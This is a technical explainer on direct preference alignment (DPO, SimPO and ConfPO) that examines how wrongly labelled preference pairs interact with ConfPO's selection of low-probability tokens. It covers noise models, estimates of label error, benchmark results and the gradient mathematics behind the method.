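# Do Direct Alignment Methods That Focus on Low-Confidence Tokens Amplify Wrong Preference Labels?

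## Preference pairs, direct alignment and wrong labels

Direct alignment methods fine-tune a language model on comparisons between responses. A labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write that response and less likely to write the other. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Developers use these methods to make a model more helpful or safer after it has learned to predict text, without needing a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

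Some of the comparisons are labeled wrongly. In DPO, a wrong label affects every token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit) in both responses. A newer method, ConfPO, trains only on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. These also tend to have the largest gradients, meaning that they have the most effect on the model's parameters. When the label is wrong, concentrating on these tokens might therefore do more damage than using them all. Whether it does depends first on how a comparison becomes an update to the model, and on what researchers mean by a wrong label.

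### How a preference pair is made

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The responses usually come from language models. According to *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training with unreliable labels, the makers of the widely used dataset UltraFeedback Binarized started with 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various models, and used GPT-4's scores to select two of the four. Other datasets rely on human judgments. In MultiPref, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. Developers can also take labels from a reward model, a network that scores each response.

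The usual link between the quality of two responses and the label is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly. The probability that a labeller prefers response y_w to response y_l (w for winner, l for loser) is then

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Even a labeller who follows this model perfectly will sometimes pick the worse response, and more often when the two rewards are close.

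### The DPO and SimPO losses

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards from it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. DPO skips the reward model by reading a reward off the language model's own probabilities. Write π for the policy (the language model in training) and π_ref for the reference model (a frozen starting copy of it). The implicit reward is

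r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole response y after the prompt x, and β is a positive constant that comes from the penalty for drifting. Z(x) is a normalising term. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

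L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The quantity inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.69 when the margin is zero, shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and rises roughly linearly as the margin becomes more negative.

SimPO, a later variant, changes two things. As Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, explain, DPO needs a reference model during training that plays no part when the model is in use, and its reward adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, which biases it with respect to length. SimPO drops the reference model and divides by length:

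L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

Neither loss mentions tokens except to count them, but tokens are what both consist of. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum:

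log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, the tokens before t)

A response of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.95 has a log-probability of about −3.4, and the third token contributes −3.0 of it. DPO and SimPO still give every token in a response the same coefficient, which is β in DPO and β/|y| in SimPO. ConfPO modifies SimPO by keeping only the low-probability tokens in the sum.

### The update from one pair

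The gradient of the loss tells us which way training moves the parameters. For DPO, writing m for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor σ(−m) is a single number for the whole pair and sets the size of the push. If the policy already favours the chosen response by a margin of 2, the factor is 0.12. At zero it is 0.5, and at −2, where the policy's implicit rewards contradict the label, it is 0.88. The SimPO gradient has the same form, but its factor is σ(γ − m), where m is the SimPO margin before subtracting γ, and each response's gradient is divided by that response's length.

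Flipping a pair's label swaps the two responses, so the bracket changes sign and the factor becomes σ(m) instead of σ(−m). At the start of DPO training, the policy and reference are identical, so every pair has a factor of 0.5 and a flipped label doesn't change the size of the update. Once the policy has learned to rank a pair correctly with a margin of 2, a correct label on that pair gets a factor of 0.12 and a flipped one gets 0.88. Liang and colleagues call this weighting risky for this reason. The effect occurs in ordinary DPO and applies to whole pairs, so a fair test of token selection has to measure what selection adds to it.

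### Four things called noise

Researchers use the word "noise" for several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip, where a labeller loses concentration, misreads the guidelines or clicks the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for such errors, where a true label exists but something has obscured it. Slips can affect any pair, including easy ones.

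Other errors cluster on pairs where the two responses are close in quality. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates two kinds of such errors. One imitates the randomness in human judgement using the Bradley-Terry formula with an adjustable temperature. The other imitates an imperfect reward model by adding a Gaussian error with standard deviation δ to each response's score. The label flips when the difference between the two errors, which has a variance of 2δ², outweighs the true gap between the responses. This happens most easily when the gap is small.

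People who have read both responses carefully can also disagree, because one wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one. In such cases there may be no correct label to flip. *Maximizing Signal* treats this disagreement as signal that researchers should record and analyse. Most preference training can't do this because it needs one label per pair. Whichever label the dataset keeps will be wrong for some of the people who judged the pair.

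Finally, a label can be right about a response as a whole and misleading about parts of it. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that gives each token its own weight, uses the example of a question about the capital of Australia. The chosen response names Canberra and explains that it was built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The rejected response names Sydney, "as it is the largest city". Sydney is the largest city, so most of the rejected response is harmless, but training makes all of it less probable. Similarly, if the chosen response had also given a wrong founding date, training would make that date more probable even though the label was correct.

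For token-level methods, this last kind of error is quite different from a flipped label. A local error gives a few tokens the wrong training signal and leaves the rest correct, so a good selection rule could separate the two. A flipped label makes the signal wrong for the whole pair.

### Two standard noise models

To study wrong labels under controlled conditions, researchers mostly use one of two rules to produce them. In the ε-mislabelled model, each label flips with probability ε, regardless of what the pair contains. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines this model formally. The labels are clean at ε = 0 and carry no information at ε = 0.5.

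In the α-uncertain model the chance of a flip depends on the pair. If y_w is the truly better response, then, in the notation of Zhu and colleagues,

flip probability = 1 − σ( α · [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

The positive number α measures how reliably the labeller picks the response with the higher reward. With α = 1, the labeller mislabels 38% of pairs whose rewards differ by 0.5 and 5% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3. With α = 0.5, those error rates rise to 44% and 18%, and as α approaches zero, the error rate approaches 50% for every pair. Im and Li write the same model with ω = 1/α, so a larger ω means more noise.

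At α = 1 this formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If we count every choice of the lower-reward response as a "flipped" label, a labeller who behaves exactly as the theory behind DPO assumes will still flip a good many labels. The settings that Gao and colleagues used show roughly how many. They trained a large reward model to serve as the truth and adjusted the temperature (1/α) of their simulated labeller until it reached a target noise rate. On summaries of Reddit posts, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. A Bradley-Terry labeller, with a temperature of 1, would therefore have a noise rate between 20 and 25% on the first task and between 25 and 30% on the second. These values depend on the scale of that reward model's scores, but they show that a high noise rate doesn't require careless labellers.

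Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a more general model, in which each flip direction has its own rate and both rates can vary from pair to pair. They also work out how flips change DPO's target. Suppose 90% of clean labels would favour response A over response B. The reward difference that minimises the DPO loss is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 30% of labels flip at random, only 66% still favour A, and the target drops to log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. A still ranks above B, but the target reward difference is more than two thirds smaller.

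All of these models assume one true reward per response. None of them represents people who want different things, and none represents local errors.

### Where the figure of 20 to 40% comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues write that this share of annotations in commonly used datasets contains "labeling errors", and cite ROPO. In ROPO, Liang and colleagues use the looser term "preference noise" for noise at those levels from both human and machine annotators. They cite Gao and colleagues along with six earlier studies. Gao and colleagues had compiled a table from the same six: *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues), *RLAIF* (Lee and colleagues), *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues), *SLiC-HF* (Zhao and colleagues), *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues), and *UltraFeedback*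 (Cui and colleagues). Their table follows.

| Labeller | Dataset | Share counted as noisy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% | Zheng |
| AI judge | MT-Bench | 15–34% | Zheng |
| AI judge | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% | Zheng |
| AI judge | Reddit TL;DR summaries | 22% | Lee |
| AI judge | Anthropic helpful and harmless dialogues | about 28–30% | Lee |
| AI judge | Meta helpfulness and safety data | about 41% | Touvron |
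| Reward model | Reddit TL;DR summaries | 21–27% | Zhao; Munos |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% | Cui |
| Reward model | WebGPT comparisons | 35% | Cui |
| Reward model | Meta helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% | Touvron |

Only one of the ten rows is about human labels. The other nine show how often a machine's choice differed from a human's. That rate is a reasonable estimate of label noise if a developer uses that machine to label training data and the human choices are correct. It is weak evidence of the error rate in datasets that people labelled.

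Gao and colleagues describe the human row as the share of noisy preferences from crowdworkers, but Jha, working with the same benchmark's 3,355 human votes, describes the raters as the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts. The figure looks like a rate of disagreement between people, not an error rate. If every pair had a right answer and two raters each got it wrong independently 11% of the time, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. To disagree on 37%, each would need to be wrong about 24% of the time. So even if all the disagreement came from mistakes, something like 11 to 24% of individual labels would be wrong. If some of it reflects real differences in preference, the share is lower.

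Jha found that the two experts labeling each pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. To avoid tie-breaking rules, he then compared experts with crowdworkers on only the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of those pairs, but many of the differences involved a tie, and the groups named opposite winners on only 9.2%. Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because pairs with unanimous groups are easier. Across the tie-breaking rules he tried on the full dataset, the rate of such reversals ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair.

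One of Jha's results is weak evidence against the α-uncertain model, in which labels flip mainly when responses are close. If that model were right, experts and crowdworkers should agree more often when one response comes from a much stronger model, but the two groups' majority labels differed on 51.4% of pairs between widely separated models and 48.1% of pairs between closely matched ones. The evidence is weak because the average gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular responses, and a good part of the disagreement may be a matter of taste.

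Machine labels can depend on the order in which the judge sees the two responses, and researchers can measure this without knowing which response is better. Jha showed three open-weight AI judges the same pairs in both orders, and the judges reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of them. If one response really is better, a judge that reverses itself must be wrong in one of the two orders. Labels collected in a single random order would then be wrong on about half of those pairs, or between 12 and 22% of the total.

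Im and Li cite concerns from two other groups that more than 25% of the human labels are noisy in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, a standard dataset in this field. If the true rate is anywhere near that, experiments that deliberately flip labels contain more noise than their flip rates suggest. In a dataset with 20% wrong labels, flipping a random 40% of all labels corrects some of the wrong ones but leaves 44% of the total wrong, and the "clean" comparison run still has 20% wrong labels.

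## How ConfPO selects low-confidence tokens, and what it gained

Yoon and colleagues presented ConfPO at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They designed it to stop SimPO from updating on tokens that have little to do with why one response is better than another, not to handle wrong labels. Earlier methods looked for the important tokens by having GPT-4 annotate them, training an extra model, or running the policy several times on altered prompts. ConfPO uses only the token probabilities that SimPO already computes.

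### The selection rule

Running the policy over a prompt and a response gives a probability for every token in the response:

p_t = π(y_t | x, the tokens before t)

ConfPO averages these probabilities to get a threshold for that response:

τ = (1/|y|) Σ_t p_t

Each token then gets a mask value s_t, which is 1 if p_t ≤ τ and 0 otherwise. The chosen and rejected responses each have their own threshold. The loss is SimPO's loss, restricted to the tokens whose mask value is 1:

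L_ConfPO = −log σ( (β/n_w) Σ_t s_t log p_t − (β/n_l) Σ_t s_t log p_t − γ )

The first sum runs over the chosen response and the second over the rejected one, and n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens the rule selects in each.

The four-token response from the previous section has probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.95. Their average is 0.675, so ConfPO keeps only the third token, whose probability is below that average. SimPO would average all four log-probabilities and get −0.84, while ConfPO uses the third token's log-probability, which is −3.0.

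"Low confidence" is relative to the average token probability in the same response. If a response's tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.99, the average is 0.96 and the rule selects the token at 0.90, even though the policy gave it a high probability. Every response has at least one token at or below its average, so no response drops out of training.

Dividing by the number of selected tokens gives each one more weight. In the four-token example, the third token's coefficient rises from β/4 in SimPO to β in ConfPO. If the rule selects 40% of the tokens in a long response, each selected token gets 2.5 times its SimPO coefficient at the same β. Yoon and colleagues partly offset this by using a smaller β. The ratio is about 1.9 with their settings for Mistral-Base (β of 1.5, against 2.0 for SimPO) and 1.25 with those for Llama-3-Base (1.0 against 2.0). These ratios leave out the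 factor that multiplies the whole pair, which also differs between the two methods. One table in the paper's appendix gives the loss with the full response length in the denominator, which would leave the selected tokens' coefficients as they are in SimPO. The table is probably a mistake, because the main text divides by the number of selected tokens wherever it states the loss, but anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

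The version of ConfPO for DPO has no such division:

L_ConfPO-DPO = −log σ( β Σ_t s_t log [ π(y_w,t) / π_ref(y_w,t) ] − β Σ_t s_t log [ π(y_l,t) / π_ref(y_l,t) ] )

Here π(y_w,t) stands for the probability of token t of the chosen response, given what comes before it. The mask still depends only on the policy's probabilities, not the reference model's. In this version, each selected token keeps the same coefficient β as in ordinary DPO, and the other tokens drop out of the sum.

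The label determines which response the loss pushes up and which it pushes down, but it doesn't affect which tokens are selected. ConfPO recomputes the mask of selected tokens from the current policy at each training step. Yoon and colleagues train for a single epoch (one pass through the data), so each pair gets one mask, based on what the policy has learned by the time it reaches that pair. Tokens outside the mask can still change in probability, since all tokens depend on the same parameters.

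### An example: sorting five numbers

Yoon and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first one. The chosen response sorts them correctly and answers 99. The rejected response gives the order as 22, 13, 99, 5, 1 and answers 1.

In this example, the model splits "22" into two tokens, one for each digit. The probability of the first 2 can fall below the average because several numbers could have come next. The second 2 is easy to predict after the first, so the rule skips it. The rule does select the wrong answer, 1, at the end of the rejected response, because that token is improbable even given the response's mistaken list, which starts with 22. When the label is correct, training therefore lowers the probability of the token that makes the final answer wrong and does not target the predictable words around it.

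The final 1 also shows that "confidence" can be a misleading word. In their summary for lay readers, Yoon and colleagues write that ConfPO monitors the model's confidence "as it generates a response". During training, however, the policy scores existing text, which in some of the datasets came from other models. ConfPO treats a token with a probability of 0.05 the same way whether the policy spreads the remaining probability over many tokens or puts 90% on a single different one.

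The case for selecting improbable tokens comes partly from psycholinguistics. In surprisal theory, the information in a word is −log p, where p is the word's probability in context. A token with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0, and one with probability 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05. But surprisal measures information about what a text says, not about which text is better. An unusual synonym has high surprisal but may not matter to the reader at all. Experiments are needed to determine whether low-probability tokens carry information about preference.

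### Three observations about gradients and preference

Yoon and colleagues first measured the size of each token's gradient of log p_t while training the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Base. In both chosen and rejected responses, most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Each plotted distribution came from only 10 sampled sentences, which is enough to show a long tail but too few to measure its length precisely.

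Selecting the large-gradient tokens directly would take a lot of compute because each token would need its own backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient). The researchers therefore looked for a signal that was easier to compute and found that a token's probability works well. Less probable tokens tended to have larger gradients, and the Spearman correlation between probability and gradient size, which compares rankings rather than raw values, was strongly negative throughout training. When the researchers split tokens at the response's average probability, the two groups had clearly different gradient sizes. The next section explains how this link follows largely from calculus.

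Yoon and colleagues take large gradients as a sign that a token matters for preference, but the measurements don't establish this. The gradient of log p_t depends on the policy and the text up to that token, not on the other response or the label, so it would be just as large if nobody had compared the two responses.

Their third experiment is better evidence. They trained with SimPO on all tokens, only high-confidence tokens (those above the average probability), or only low-confidence tokens (those below it). In all three runs, the policy came to give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one on most training pairs, with the reward computed on the tokens that run used. But the models' outputs scored very differently on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark described below. Training on low-confidence tokens beat training on all tokens, while training on high-confidence tokens brought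 little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The researchers repeated all three analyses with DPO and saw the same patterns.

So low-confidence tokens are more useful to train on, at least for these models and this benchmark. It is less clear whether this is because they carry more information about preference. A token that already has a probability of 0.95 can gain at most about 0.05 in log-probability, so training only on such tokens has to create most of the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response. Much of the wording this makes less likely will be ordinary, predictable wording that good responses need too. This might explain why training on high-confidence tokens did poorly, even if those tokens carry as much information about preference as the others, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test it.

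### Results against SimPO

The main experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two setups. In the Base setup, each model had learned to follow instructions from an open dataset before preference training. In the Instruct setup, the researchers started from the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. They measured win rates on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. It gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which is meant to remove the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 on 500 harder, mostly technical prompts.

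Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO for the comparison. For Arena-Hard, the scores that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) originally published in *SimPO* are also useful. In the table below, each arrow goes from the retrained SimPO to ConfPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Average output length, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (%) | Arena-Hard, SimPO as published (%) |
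|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 27.1 → 28.9 | 23.4 → 26.7 | 1996 → 2021 | 13.8 → 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 37.0 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | 2023 → 1981 | 21.0 → 22.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 27.0 → 28.3 | 25.7 → 32.7 | 1901 → 2885 | 21.1 → 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 48.8 → 49.1 | 44.4 → 45.0 | 1795 → 1817 | 32.6 → 32.8 | 33.8 |

ConfPO scores higher than the retrained SimPO in all twelve comparisons, but other methods in the paper sometimes score higher than ConfPO. On Arena-Hard, the older method CPO reached 22.6% with Mistral-Instruct, and R-DPO reached 33.1% with Llama-3-Instruct.

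The largest gain by far was 7.0 points, in Llama-3-Base's raw win rate. But the model's outputs became 52% longer, and its length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.3 points, so most of the 7-point gain probably reflects the judge's bias toward long answers. The other three models gained less, between 0.6 and 3.3 points raw and between 0.3 and 2.1 points length-controlled. Their output length hardly changed, so length can't explain these gains.

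Only the 7-point gain is clearly larger than the noise, and it came with much longer outputs. The paper gives standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.7 points for the AlpacaEval win rates of SimPO and ConfPO. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The true figure is probably a little lower because both models answer the same prompts. The consistent direction of the gains is some evidence that selection helps, but if it made no difference, all four models would still improve on a given measure one time in sixteen.

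The paper's appendix lists the same 95% confidence interval, 15.1 to 18.0, and the same average length, 699, for all four ConfPO scores on Arena-Hard. Three of the four scores lie outside that interval. These values match those that Meng and colleagues had published for SimPO on Mistral-Base, so they look like a copying error. Two of the retrained SimPO's scores also fall outside their listed intervals. It scored 13.8% on Mistral-Base, where the interval is again 15.1 to 18.0, and 21.1% on Llama-3-Base, where the interval starts at 21.6. The appendix also gives ConfPO's score on Mistral-Instruct as 22.7%, while the main table gives 22.4%. These discrepancies don't mean the scores are wrong, but they leave the Arena-Hard gains without usable error bars.

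The published SimPO scores also call for caution. The retrained SimPO scored 2.8 points below the published Arena-Hard result on Mistral-Base and 2.3 points below it on Llama-3-Base. Against the published scores, ConfPO's average gain across the four models drops from about 1.9 points to 0.3, and on Llama-3-Instruct it loses by a point. The retrained baseline is fairer in principle because the same team trained both models on the same hardware. But if retraining SimPO with its published settings can move the score by more than two points, a gain of two or three points from a single training run isn't strong evidence. The AlpacaEval scores can't be compared this way because Yoon and colleagues used a different version of the judge.

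The two methods also had different amounts of tuning. For ConfPO, the researchers tried values of β from 1.0 to 2.0 and of γ from 0.5 to 2.5, and kept the best setting for each model. For SimPO, they used the settings from Meng and colleagues' search, which covered β of 2.0 and 2.5 and γ up to 1.6. On Llama-3-Base, ConfPO used β = 1.0 and γ = 2.0, which is outside the range of that search. Some of the gain might therefore come from the new settings rather than from selecting tokens.

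Another of Yoon and colleagues' experiments partly addresses this worry. They trained SimPO and ConfPO on the two Base models with various hyperparameters and plotted alignment performance against each policy's KL divergence from its starting point (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Preference training often helps up to some distance and then hurts, which researchers call overoptimization. ConfPO's curve was above SimPO's on both models, so its advantage wasn't confined to a single lucky setting. The researchers suggest, but don't separately test, that leaving out unimportant tokens avoids pointless changes to the policy.

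Selecting low-confidence tokens also improved on DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1 to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and from 25.4 to 29.4% on Llama-3-Base, both larger gains than ConfPO made over SimPO on that measure. The raw win rate rose by almost four points on each model, but for Llama-3-Base that is only about half of the gain over SimPO. The DPO baseline was a checkpoint that Meng and colleagues had released, so it and the ConfPO model came from different teams' training runs.

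### Random tokens and other thresholds

The rule selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training on the Base models, and by the end it selected 45% on Mistral-Base and 49% on Llama-3-Base. The share stays below half because a minority of very improbable tokens pulls the average down. The selected tokens were spread almost evenly through the responses, so the rule doesn't just target one part, such as the opening words.

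ConfPO uses fewer than half the tokens, so it might work simply because it trains on less. To check, the researchers selected the same share of tokens at random. Length-controlled win rates fell to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and 24.0% on Llama-3-Base, 3 to 4 points below SimPO and 4 to 6 points below ConfPO. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The researchers don't report whether they searched for β and γ separately for the random version.

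The exact threshold seems to matter less. Yoon and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of 0.6 and the geometric average of the token probabilities. The geometric average is never higher than the ordinary average, so using it as the threshold never selects more tokens.

| Threshold | Mistral-Base, length-controlled / raw (%) | Llama-3-Base, length-controlled / raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SimPO) | 27.1 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 25.7 |
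| Fixed at 0.6 | 28.2 / 26.2 | 27.6 / 27.5 |
| Geometric average | 27.2 / 26.3 | 28.1 / 28.8 |
| Ordinary average (ConfPO) | 28.9 / 26.7 | 28.3 / 32.7 |

On Llama-3-Base, setting the threshold with the ordinary average instead of the geometric one adds 3.9 points to the raw win rate but only 0.2 to the length-controlled win rate. More than half of the headline gain of 7 points therefore depends on which average is used.

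*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) independently compared training on low-confidence tokens with training on random ones, as part of a search for ways to make DPO more efficient. It kept a fixed share of tokens, either those with the lowest probability under the current policy or a random selection. With 80% of tokens kept and training on UltraFeedback, the low-confidence version scored higher by 0.37 points on Pythia-2.8B, 0.51 on Qwen3-4B and 0.26 on Qwen3-8B, averaged over six or eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

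On a second dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, Wu and colleagues varied the share of tokens kept from 10 to 90% with Qwen3-4B. The difference between low-confidence and random selection changed sign from one share to the next and never exceeded 0.32 points. At 40%, which is close to ConfPO's share, random selection scored 0.2 points higher. The differences were larger on individual tasks. At 30%, low-confidence selection scored 4.7 points lower on a set of hard mathematics problems and 1.0 higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

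These differences are much smaller than the 4 to 6 points in Yoon and colleagues' control. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of low-confidence tokens depends on the data and on what the evaluation measures, but they don't refute ConfPO. Wu and colleagues measured correct answers on these tasks, whereas AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers. They also used one training run per rule, and their loss keeps DPO's reference model while averaging over the selected tokens.

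### The labels behind these results

All the preference labels in ConfPO's training data came from AI models. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels rest on GPT-4's scores. For the Instruct models, Yoon and colleagues reused data that Meng and colleagues had made from UltraFeedback's prompts. Meng and colleagues had each model write five responses to every prompt, scored them with a reward model called PairRM, and labelled the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Taking the two extremes should widen the gap in quality and so reduce wrong labels, but all five responses came from the same model and may have been close in quality. Meng and colleagues also found that ranking the responses with a stronger reward model gave significantly better results, so PairRM's labels could have been better.

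Nobody has reported how many of these labels are wrong. ConfPO did at least as well as the retrained SimPO on the same data, so the existing noise didn't cancel out the benefit of selecting tokens. But selection could still have made the wrong labels more harmful. ConfPO might gain a lot from the correct labels and lose a little more than SimPO from the wrong ones, and the benchmark scores would show only the net effect.

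To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to flip a known share of labels and train both methods on the result. Yoon and colleagues report no such experiment. They list as limitations that the method needs a deeper theoretical explanation, including of its effects on alignment and overoptimization, and that it might not carry over to other direct alignment methods or model sizes. They don't mention wrong labels. When they write that training on all tokens can introduce "noise", they mean tokens that have little to do with the preference, and they assume the label is right.

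## Why low-probability tokens have large gradients

ConfPO selects tokens by their probability because Yoon and colleagues found empirically that improbable tokens tend to have large gradients. Most of this correlation comes from the softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities.

### The gradient at the model's output

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. If z_j is the logit of token j, the softmax gives that token the probability

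p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_i e^(z_i)

Suppose that token k comes next in the training text. The logarithm of its probability is

log p_k = z_k − log Σ_i e^(z_i)

The gradient of this quantity has one entry for each logit. The first term contributes 1 to the entry for token k and nothing to the others, while the second contributes −p_j to the entry for every token j. The entries are therefore

1 − p_k for token k, and −p_j for every other token j

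A step that makes token k more probable raises its logit in proportion to the probability it still lacks. It also lowers each competitor's logit in proportion to that competitor's probability. The norm (the length) of the gradient is

√( (1 − p_k)² + Σ_{j≠k} p_j² )

The competitors' probabilities always add up to 1 − p_k, but the sum of their squares depends on how they are spread. If a single competitor has all the remaining probability, the sum is (1 − p_k)². If thousands of competitors share it, the sum is close to zero. Writing p for the token's probability, the norm therefore lies between two multiples of 1 − p:

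1 − p ≤ norm ≤ √2 (1 − p)

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) derives this bound with a very slightly higher lower limit. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026) sums the absolute values of the entries instead of their squares and gets exactly 2(1 − p). Both papers are about reinforcement learning, but these results depend only on the softmax, so they apply equally to DPO and SimPO.

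For a token with p = 0.95, the gradient norm is between 0.05 and 0.07. For one with p = 0.10, it is between 0.90 and 1.27, roughly 18 times as large. Lowering p further makes little difference. At p = 0.001, the lower end of the range is 0.999, only 11% above its value at p = 0.10. The difference arises mainly because predictable tokens have tiny gradients, not because very improbable tokens have enormous ones.

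This is the gradient at the logits, but training changes parameters throughout the network. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to earlier layers. If no layer increases the size of a gradient by more than some fixed factor, then the gradient at any earlier layer is at most a constant times 1 − p, so a nearly certain token has a small gradient at every layer.

Their matching lower bound is less secure because it assumes that no layer reduces a nonzero gradient to zero. The output layer turns a few thousand numbers into logits for a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens, so some nonzero gradients with respect to the logits must become zero when they are propagated back through it. The evidence that improbable tokens keep their large gradients all the way to the parameters is therefore empirical. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient norm over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter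 model was roughly proportional to 1 − p, which agrees with the correlation Yoon and colleagues saw.

### What ConfPO's own explanation leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the link differently. They use the chain rule to write the norm as a ratio:

‖∇log p‖ = ‖∇p‖ / p

They argue that the norm must fall as p rises if the denominator accounts for most of the variation in this ratio. To check whether it does, they computed Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide an outcome among the factors that jointly produced it. They used a version that allows the numerator and denominator to depend on each other. In both Base models, the denominator accounted for much more of the variation than the numerator did.

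The numerator, ‖∇p‖, also depends on p. At the logits, it lies between p(1 − p) and √2 p(1 − p), so dividing by p cancels the first factor and leaves the 1 − p that we derived above. A token with p = 0.001 therefore has roughly 1.1 times the gradient of one with p = 0.10, not the 100 times it would have if the numerator were constant. Among predictable tokens, nearly all of the change in the gradient comes from the numerator. Between p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, the denominator changes by only 4%, but the gradient falls about fivefold.

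The Shapley result is a second measurement, although Yoon and colleagues call it theoretical support. It shows which quantity varied more among the tokens they sampled, but doesn't explain why the gradient vanishes near p = 1 or levels off near p = 0.

### How much selection changes the update

If a response has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and 40 with a probability of 0.30, the average is 0.69, so ConfPO selects the 40 tokens below it. SimPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by the same coefficient, so we can compare the two groups by adding up 1 − p over the tokens in each.

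| | SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens at 0.95 | 60 × 0.05 = 3 | left out |
| 40 tokens at 0.30 | 40 × 0.70 = 28 | 28 |
| Tokens to divide by | 100 | 40 |
| Total after dividing | 0.31 | 0.70 |

When SimPO trains on all 100 tokens, the 40 improbable ones account for 28 of the 31 units, or about 90%. Training on only those 40 removes the other 10%, but dividing by 40 instead of 100 multiplies each selected token's coefficient by 2.5, so the total becomes 2.3 times as large. The DPO version doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so its total falls from 31 to 28.

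Yoon and colleagues used a smaller β, which offsets part of this increase, and a lower learning rate could offset the rest. Lowering the learning rate may not even be necessary, because language models are usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If all gradients grew by the same factor, that factor would mostly cancel.

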